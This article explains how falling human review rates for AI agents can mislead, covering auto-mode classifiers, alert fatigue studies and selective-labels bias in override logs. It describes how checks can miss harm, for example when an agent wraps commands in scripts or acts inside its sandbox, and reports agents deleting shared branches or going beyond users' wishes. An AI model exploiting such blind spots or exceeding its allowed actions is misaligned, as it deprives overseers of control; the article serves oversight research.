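# Falling human review rates for AI agents: what they measure and how to keep oversight coverage

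## What is a review rate, and why is a falling one counted as success?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act as well as answer, for example by running code, sending messages, changing records or paying invoices. Some of these actions do damage that is hard to undo, so organisations that deploy agents usually have people examine part of the work. The review rate is the share of an agent's actions that a person examines, before or after they take effect.

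At the start of 2026, most actions by AI agents had some human involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73% had a person somewhere in the process, based on a random sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. The figure is rough because Claude itself classified the actions, from partial context. Since then, agent makers have moved towards fewer stops for human review. Organisations often count a falling review rate as a sign that the agent is working well, and sometimes it is, but the rate can also fall because someone loosened the check, because the work got easier, or because harmful actions now take a form the check does not detect.

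### One action, from request to decision

In the simplest design, the agent proposes an action and an automated check gives it a risk score. If the score is above a set threshold, the system escalates the action to a person, who either approves it or overrides it by rejecting, changing or reversing it. If the score is below the threshold, the action proceeds without review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, stored on the user's machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

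With manual approval, the default on most of the product's paid plans until August 2026, the command would have waited for the user to click "approve". In auto mode, the system automatically allows tools that only read or search files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which version control makes easy to inspect later. A deletion on a shared server fits neither category, so it goes to a classifier, a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations of them. A quick first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the command, a slower second pass reasons about it in more detail. The default rules, which the software developer Simon Willison has quoted, list deleting remote branches as a destructive operation. The classifier blocks the command, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a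 safer approach. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

This system uses no numerical score, so its "threshold" depends on the wording of the rules and how cautious the first pass is. The system stopped the deletion, but no human looked at it, so it does not raise the review rate. An organisation that wants a person to decide every such deletion can write an explicit "ask" rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

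### What the rates measure, and who can see them

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a quarter. A careful reviewer with unlimited time would judge 100 of them harmful. The check sends 1,000 to a person, including 60 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Unreviewed | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |

Suppose also that the reviewer stops 45 of the 60 harmful actions and mistakenly rejects 15 harmless ones. Then:

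- The review rate is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.
- The override rate, the share of reviewed actions that the reviewer rejects, changes or reverses, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.
- The catch rate, the share of harmful actions put before the reviewer that the reviewer stops, is 45 out of 60, or 75%.
- The unreviewed harm rate, the share of unreviewed actions that a careful reviewer would have judged harmful, is 40 out of 9,000, or about 0.44%.
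- Oversight coverage is the share of actions with a known, non-zero chance of being examined by a reviewer able to catch harm. If the check is the only route to a person, coverage is 10%.

Coverage can be much higher than the review rate. If the organisation also picks one in fifty of the unflagged actions at random and has a competent person review them, the review rate rises only to 11.8%, but coverage rises to 100% because every action has some known chance of review.

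The organisation cannot directly observe any of the four inner cells in the table. It knows the row totals and, for the top row, the reviewer's verdicts. Those verdicts, 60 overrides and 940 approvals, match the true counts only because the 15 misses and 15 false alarms cancel out. Measuring the catch rate requires checking the reviewer, for instance with a planted test case, which is a known harmful item added to the queue without real effect. For the bottom row, the organisation has only the total and any complaints or outages that come to light. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled because the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out.

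Something similar happened with calls to the US Social Security Administration. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month the year after. (Some of the increase may be due to a counting change, since the agency switched platforms and for a time counted automated responses instead of calls.) In the survey that followed calls, 87% of respondents reported that the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated system never got that survey, so the 87% leaves out the group that was growing fast. The agency did read transcripts of automated calls and gather comments through its website.

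In hospital studies of medication alerts, an "override" is a clinician's decision to go ahead despite the warning, which is the opposite of what the word means here. A hospital override rate of 90% would mean that clinicians let nine in ten flagged orders through. Calling these decisions "dismissals" would be less confusing.

### Why organisations want fewer reviews

The most obvious reason is money. In Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, a call handled by a human representative costs around $5 to $10, and an agent session that resolves the request costs about 50 cents. Review can also use up the time the agent was supposed to save. In *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, Fateh and Liu (2026) recommend that Google Cloud's customers track the time between the agent finishing and a person approving, because the agent saves no time if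 review takes longer than doing the task by hand.

Review also causes delay. An agent that can work for hours is of little use if it stops every few minutes to wait for someone who is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode submit about 25% more batches of code changes. This is weak evidence that fewer stops caused the increase, because the keenest users may also be the ones who switched.

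There is also a good safety argument for fewer stops, because a reviewer has limited attention and harmless requests use it up. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, respond when constant prompts frustrate them. Some remove the restrictions altogether, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had written rules that let through any command beginning with the word "python". Removing pointless prompts may therefore make people more likely to keep the important ones and read them carefully.

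Standard business measures improve when the review rate falls. Microsoft's metric reference defines the escalation rate as the share of engaged sessions that the agent hands to a person, and Microsoft advises builders to reduce it. For agents that work without a conversation, the same reference has a "touchless rate", the share of transactions completed end to end with no human intervention. Call centres use a containment rate, the share of conversations that finish inside the automated system. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2022) told customer service leaders to "enhance customer containment". By September 2026, Gartner (2026) was warning them against chatbots that act as "containment traps" and recommending a visible path to a human agent whenever the chatbot cannot resolve the issue with high confidence.

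Banking has the oldest version of this measure, the straight-through processing rate. The ECB's *Payments and markets glossary* defines straight-through processing as the automated end-to-end processing of trades or payment transfers, and banks track the share of payments processed this way. Bank of America tells clients in *Straight-through processing (STP) best practices* that a higher rate saves them repair charges and gets money to recipients sooner. The first step it recommends is to improve the data in the payment order. This is a sound way to raise the rate, because payments with fewer errors need less human attention, but a bank could also raise it by checking less.

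These measures can also count silence as success. Microsoft defines a session as resolved if the user answers "yes" when asked whether the agent helped, or does not answer at all. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found a related problem in the US tax agency's chat services. Officials had credited automated chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, but nobody had done the analysis to support this. Staff closing a live chat used the same code, "resolved or deflected", whether the taxpayer had received an answer or been referred to another office. The agency's performance analysis also left out 136,838 people who gave up or lost the connection before reaching staff in 2023 and 2024.

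Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A review rate that nobody is trying to lower carries some information about the agent. Once a manager's bonus depends on lowering it, the easiest way to do so is to send less of the agent's work to a person, regardless of what the agent is doing.

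### Four ways to get the same fall

Suppose the invented agent's review rate falls from 10% to 5% the next quarter, while it still takes 10,000 actions. Here are four ways that could happen.

| What changed | Harmful, reviewed | Harmful, unreviewed | Unreviewed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the fall) | 60 | 40 | 0.44% |
| The agent behaves more safely | 30 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Someone raised the threshold | 45 | 55 | 0.58% |
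| The agent gets different tasks | 30 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Harm takes a form the check does not flag | 30 | 70 | 0.74% |

The hope is that a falling review rate reflects safer behaviour, and some evidence points that way. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two changes together are better evidence than either alone, but an agent can complete a task and still do harm, for example by deleting someone's branches. Stronger evidence would be a drop in harm among unreviewed actions, found by later checking those actions on the same kinds of task as before.

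The threshold for review can rise without any change in the agent, and often without a manager's decision. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule reduces the number of approval prompts. Replacing the human with an automated reviewer also lowers the count. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often. To detect this cause, an organisation needs a dated record of its thresholds and rules so that it can run the old settings on the new actions. If the old settings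 flag 10% again, the change in settings explains the fall. In the example, the share of harmful actions in the review queue also rises from 6% to 9%, because the low-scoring cases are no longer in it.

A change of tasks is harder to spot, since its row in the table is identical to the row for safer behaviour. The overall review rate is an average over types of work, each weighted by its share of the total:

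overall rate = (share of type A × review rate for A) + (share of type B × review rate for B) + …

If half of an agent's actions are routine and never flagged, and the check flags 20% of the riskier half, then 10% of all actions are flagged. If the risky share falls to a quarter in the next period, the rate drops to 5% with the same agent and the same check. Even a perfect count of all harm would fall, then rise again when the risky work returned. Comparing rates within each type of task corrects for this. Anthropic suspected a similar shift when Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. The number of users had doubled, and people back from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

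The last history is the worrying one. A new version of the agent might tend to put its commands in a script and run the script, while the check reads only the command that starts the script and not its contents. Half of what the check used to flag, harmful and harmless alike, would then pass as "run script", even if the agent wasn't hiding anything. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate the command that a script assembles, to close this gap, but others remain. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full classifier let 17% through, mostly because it mistook a loosely related remark by the user for consent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could also do harm inside its sandbox, the restricted area where Codex works without asking, and their reviewer would never see it.

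In the example, the reviewed row after this change is the same as it would be for a safer agent, with 30 harmful actions and 470 harmless ones. With the same reviewer, the override rate would match too. Only the unreviewed row differs, with 70 harmful actions instead of the safer agent's 20, and detecting that difference requires examining actions that nothing flagged. A random audit of 500 of the 9,500 unreviewed actions would find between three and four harmful ones on average after this change and about one with the safer agent, a difference small enough that chance could hide it.

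## How well do people review when nearly every request is harmless?

The safety case for fewer reviews depends on how people behave when almost every request is harmless. Suppose a programmer answers 200 approval requests in a day and one of them is dangerous. They will probably notice it if they read every request, but probably not if they began clicking "approve" by reflex after the first thirty. In the second case, sending ten well-chosen requests would have been safer than sending all 200. This loss of attention, when alerts or approval requests are many and mostly harmless, is usually called alert fatigue.

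The argument works only if reviewers are bad at catching harm when they have many requests to review, and get noticeably better when they have fewer. There is good evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic published the largest direct test in August 2026, along with its decision to make auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

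The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

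If these testers had reviewed the 116 commands that the check let through, they would have stopped 6 of them, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed level.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, not from tracking anyone's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The published results also leave out how many harmless commands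 the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, so a repeat of the study by an outside group would add more than a second study by the company.

These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The 17% matters more for judging whether fewer reviews would help, because it means that testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some of them may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work, but fatigue within the session can explain only the drop from 17% to 5%. This evidence suggests that reviewers with a shorter queue would catch more dangerous commands but still miss most of them.

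Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (on the level of deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, flagged sessions are an unusual group, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

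### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession matters a good deal, because the approval rate is a mixture:

approval rate = (harmless share × share of harmless requests approved) + (harmful share × (1 − catch rate))

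If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful request and one who catches none will have approval rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart. A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with either excellent or useless reviewing.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. So people do push back when they see something to object to. But a plan is a different kind of request, because it comes before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language. A user may also reject a plan simply because they want the job done another way.

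*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, supports this reading. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working was that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Rejected plans probably reflect disagreement about the work more than concern about safety, so the 39% doesn't measure how often the same people would catch a dangerous command in a plan.

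Single prompts also give the reviewer less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt itself was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever code the script contains, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. Because the study covers only reported damage, it doesn't measure how often prompts prevented damage.

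Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful with approvals either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, and the difference from other developers could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people used agents. However, developers who inspect the line-by-line record of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. These findings come from volunteers' self-reports and show only associations.

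Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against assuming that these developers had learned to trust the agent, because repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Overload or habit?

Hospitals have studied the problem for much longer, because the software doctors use to prescribe drugs interrupts them with warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two common explanations of alert fatigue against each other. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts, and so few informative ones, that they lack the time or mental capacity to tell which ones matter. The remedy would be to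 cut uninformative alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert each time it repeats. In that case, the remedy would be to retire old alerts or change how they look.

The study covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. If overload reduces acceptance, clinicians with more alerts, more repeats and more complex work should accept fewer. If desensitisation reduces it, acceptance of a new reminder should peak early and then decline.

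Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. These reductions multiply, so with two additional reminders, acceptance was about half as likely (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance was a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of new reminders also did not generally decline over time. Of the six new reminders that the study could follow, only the flu vaccination reminder had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

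If the same holds for agents, how many requests arrive together and how many of them repeat each other should matter more than the weekly total. An organisation could then improve reviewers' attention by merging ten near-identical requests into one, without exempting any action from review.

The case against desensitisation is weaker than the case for overload. Six reminders are a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But simple overload would not explain why clinicians in their own study who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Some unmeasured difference between patients may explain it. Their study also observed clinicians without changing their alerts. It provides little evidence about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than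 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both mechanisms. The doctors complained about the volume of alerts mainly when the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or simultaneous, which fits the New York findings. But some also described growing numb to alerts over time. A mistake could shock them into reading alerts properly again, but only for a while. Interviews like these can't show how often either mechanism occurs. The drop within Anthropic's sessions also fits both, because by the fiftieth prompt a tester had done more work and seen more similar prompts.

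### When letting an alert through is correct

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 150 doctors and dentists who prescribe at a Japanese university hospital. About 81% said there were too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismiss an alert without reading it. Only a quarter of the hospital's doctors and dentists replied. A high dismissal rate isn't always a sign of fatigue, since a doctor who dismisses a warning may know that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years.

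*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors dismissing alerts. Average dismissal rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that judged whether dismissals were appropriate, between 29.4% and 100% were, depending heavily on the type of alert. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. The range for interactions is so wide that a dismissal rate alone gives almost no indication of whether the doctors were right.

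In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues include, inappropriate dismissals were riskier for patients than appropriate ones, with 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 dismissals compared with 2.74.

A high dismissal rate can be mostly justified and still hide serious misses. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) compared 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul with the patients' records. Doctors had dismissed 92.9% of the alerts, and 92.4% of all their responses were appropriate, because only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant. But they wrongly dismissed 15 of those 28, so they caught only 46% of the relevant alerts.

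These figures don't represent the whole department, because the study deliberately picked 20 alerts that doctors often dismiss. The assessors also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were right. Dismissal rates calculated from logs can also be wrong. The hospital's system recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded because the doctor withdrew the order, but in at least 155 of these cases the doctor placed the same order again within 48 hours.

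Speed is no better a measure. Newton and colleagues point out that a doctor may dismiss an alert quickly because it is familiar and they know what to do, while a slow dismissal may mean careful thought or confusion. In a review of digital work in hospitals, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) also conclude that a dismissal is "not a direct synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care". To find out whether reviewers are tired, someone has to know which items were harmful, either by reviewing records afterwards, as in Seoul, or by planting test cases.

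### People who checked and still missed the defect

Fatigue research tends to assume that a reviewer who pays attention will see the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues came closer to testing that assumption in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

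The study recorded a usable result for 71 of the hidden-defect tasks. This is how far participants got:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%.

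One task shows where the effort went wrong. The agent had to write code that totalled a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would give the right result. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero and wouldn't be.

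Participants mostly did not know they had missed something. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

Two-thirds of the tasks in this study contained a fault, and nobody faced more than six tasks. A long run of harmless requests therefore can't explain the misses, and a shorter queue would not have prevented them. Skill mattered more, with self-described beginners resolving 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Sending an action to a reviewer who can't judge it therefore raises the review rate but not oversight coverage.

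Feedback seems to have helped. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round they resolved 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence, but it resembles what the Australian doctors said about relapsing after a mistake.

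The tasks were short and artificial. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much checking, and Anthropic's testers may have felt the same.

### A model in which more review lets more harm through

If reviewers do tire, there should be a point beyond which sending them more requests makes things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculates where that point would lie under one set of assumptions. An automated check escalates actions above a risk threshold, and the reviewer's catch rate, here called reliability, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

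r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before tiring. After that, reliability falls at a rate set by the slope until it reaches r_min. Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

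A dangerous action can get through because the check never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold makes the first less likely and the second more likely. The simulation tried a range of thresholds on 125 actions by a coding agent and found the escalation rate that let the least danger through:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
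|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The 64% figure should not be used as a target, because it comes from a simulation on 125 actions with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges this and adds that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. Turan alone labelled the actions and classed 83 of them as dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers were far from perfect.

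The formula is still useful for estimating how an extra request affects the number of dangerous actions caught. Suppose a reviewer has just reached capacity and ten of the next 30 requests are dangerous. Adding one request ahead of them pushes each of the ten back one place and lowers its chance of being caught by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer on average. The extra request is worth sending only if it has more than about a 20% chance of being dangerous.

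But that loss occurs only because the extra request comes first. If the reviewer took the riskiest requests first, the less risky ones could not tire the reviewer before the risky ones were checked. Even the exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so reviewing everything in that order would stop at least as much harm as reviewing only part of it. Agents that wait for permission need an immediate answer, so their requests can't be sorted much. People who review actions afterwards can sort them in any order, so the argument for a smaller queue is weaker there.

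### How much harm the smaller queue has to keep

The number of harmful actions a reviewer stops is the number that reach them multiplied by their catch rate. Suppose an organisation cuts its requests, and a share k of the harmful ones stay in the queue. If the catch rate rises from c₀ to c₁, the reviewer stops more harm than before only when

k > c₀ / c₁

In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one. If a smaller queue restored the early rate, tired reviewers would catch more dangerous commands overall as long as the queue kept more than 29% of them (5 ÷ 17), even if everything outside it went ahead unchecked. That condition is easy to meet, but it gets harder with better reviewers. The doctors in Seoul caught 46% of the relevant alerts, so a smaller queue there would have to keep at least 46% of them to do as well, even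 if the doctors then caught every one. For the hypothetical agent in the previous section, whose reviewer catches 75%, the minimum is 75%.

Research on fatigue can help estimate c₀ and c₁, but not k, which depends on where the harm is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which means choosing requests by how bad a mistake would be. The more common approach is to drop whatever reviewers find most annoying. The Japanese hospital stopped two types of alert that doctors disliked and staff judged not critical to safety, which removed about 13,000 interruptions a month. One of them had appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after the hospital removed the alert, so at least some doctors had been acting on it. The hospital saw no resulting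 harm to patients. Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

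## Why do past overrides mislead when they set the threshold?

To shorten a review queue safely, an organisation has to know which kinds of action are harmful. The most convenient evidence is its own log of past reviews. If reviewers have rejected almost nothing in a category for months, it seems reasonable to stop asking them about it. Some hospital alert software goes further and learns from clinicians' past responses.

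Past overrides mislead because the log covers only the actions that somebody reviewed, and it records the problems the reviewer noticed, which may differ from the problems that were there.

### A rule that seems to improve everything

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and an automated check sorts them by risk score into three bands, A, B and C. People review everything in bands A and B but nothing in band C. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that they never reject a harmless action.

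| Band | Actions | Harmful | Caught | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high score) | 200 | 20 | 12 | 6% |
| B (middle) | 800 | 16 | 4 | 0.5% |
| C (low, unreviewed) | 9,000 | 45 | 0 | none |

The organisation now stops reviewing any band with an override rate under 1%, which removes band B from the queue. Later, a new version of the agent triples the harm in band C.

| | At first | Band B dropped | Harm in C triples |
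|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides per review | 1.6% | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful actions let through | 65 | 69 | 159 |

The dashboard shows only the first two rows, and both seem to improve when the rule takes effect. People do a fifth as much reviewing as before, and each review is nearly four times as likely to end in an override.

A manager could defend dropping band B. Reviewers checked 800 actions a week there and caught four harmful ones, which is 200 reviews per catch, compared with about 17 in band A. A shorter queue might also make reviewers more attentive. If the catch rate in band A rose from 60% to 80%, they would stop 16 harmful actions a week, as many as before, and at any higher rate they would stop more.

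The larger problem is that the organisation would now also miss a tripling in band B. It would have missed the one in band C even under the old settings, because nobody reviewed that band then. The rule can also only remove bands from review. A band without reviews has no override rate, so nothing in the log can return it to the queue.

### Two faults in one number

Symbols make the two faults easier to tell apart. Let Y = 1 if an action is harmful, R = 1 if a person reviews it, and O = 1 if that person overrides it. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B.

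To decide where to send reviewers, the organisation needs P(Y = 1 | band), the chance that an action in a given band is harmful. Its log contains P(O = 1 | R = 1, band), the override rate. If reviewers never reject harmless actions, the two are related like this:

P(O = 1 | R = 1, band) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, band) × P(O = 1 | Y = 1, R = 1, band)

In words, the override rate is the harm rate among reviewed actions multiplied by the catch rate. (If reviewers make mistaken rejections as well, those add a further term.)

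The override rate depends on both the harm rate and the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. In band A, a harm rate of 10% and a catch rate of 60% give an override rate of 6%. In band B, a harm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 25% give an override rate of 0.5%. Band A is five times as risky as band B, but its override rate is twelve times as high. If reviewers had caught eight of the 16 harmful actions in band B instead of four, its override rate would have reached 1% and the band would have stayed in the queue, with the same amount of harm in it.

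Reviewers probably miss harmful actions most often when the score is low. Such actions tend to look ordinary, and they may well look ordinary to a person for the same reasons that the check gave them a low score. The rule then removes review where reviewers are weakest. It might be better to send those actions to a more skilled reviewer, or to show the reviewer what a script contains, but an override rate of 0.5% doesn't show that either is needed.

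Override rates mislead even more when reviewers are tired. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session. At that catch rate, band A would have an override rate of 0.5%, and the rule would drop it as well, even though one in ten of its actions is harmful.

The selection fault affects the other factor, P(Y = 1 | R = 1, band), which describes only reviewed actions. This causes no bias in bands A and B, because people review every action there. In band C, people review nothing, so the factor is undefined. In categories where people review only some actions, the reviewed ones may be much more or much less harmful than the rest.

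Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. Planted test cases can measure the catch rate in band B, but not how much harm there is in band C. Having the same reviewers check part of band C would provide some data, but if they missed three in four harmful actions, as in band B, they would report only a quarter of the harm in that part.

### Bail hearings and biopsies

The selection fault got its current name from research on bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether a model could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. A defendant can miss a court date only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes depend on the judges' decisions, and the released defendants are not a random sample. The judge may also have acted on factors missing from the data, such as how the defendant behaved at the hearing,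 which Lakkaraju and colleagues call "unobservables".

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard treatment of it in 1983. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in his blood is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out, this leaves little information on whether men below the threshold have cancer.

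This kind of selection biases some measures of a test's accuracy more than others. If the test result alone decides who gets the definitive test, the predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are really ill) stays unbiased, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a methods article in a BMJ journal. It becomes biased if doctors also use other information about the patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that verifying only the positive results makes the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) look too high, because the false negatives aren't counted.

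The check flags 36 of the invented agent's 81 harmful actions, so its true sensitivity is 44%. But the only harmful actions anyone knows about are the ones it flagged, so an organisation that calculated sensitivity from its review log would get 100%, however bad the check was.

Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it takes the proportion of ill people among the verified patients with a given test result and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. Suppose someone had reviewed 90 of the 9,000 actions in band C and found one harmful. The correction would then estimate 100 harmful actions in the band and put the check's sensitivity at 36 out of 136, or 26%. If the review had found none, which is more likely at a harm rate of 0.5%, the estimate would be zero and the sensitivity 100% again.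 A single action would therefore change the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 26%. The PSA paper concludes from its simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

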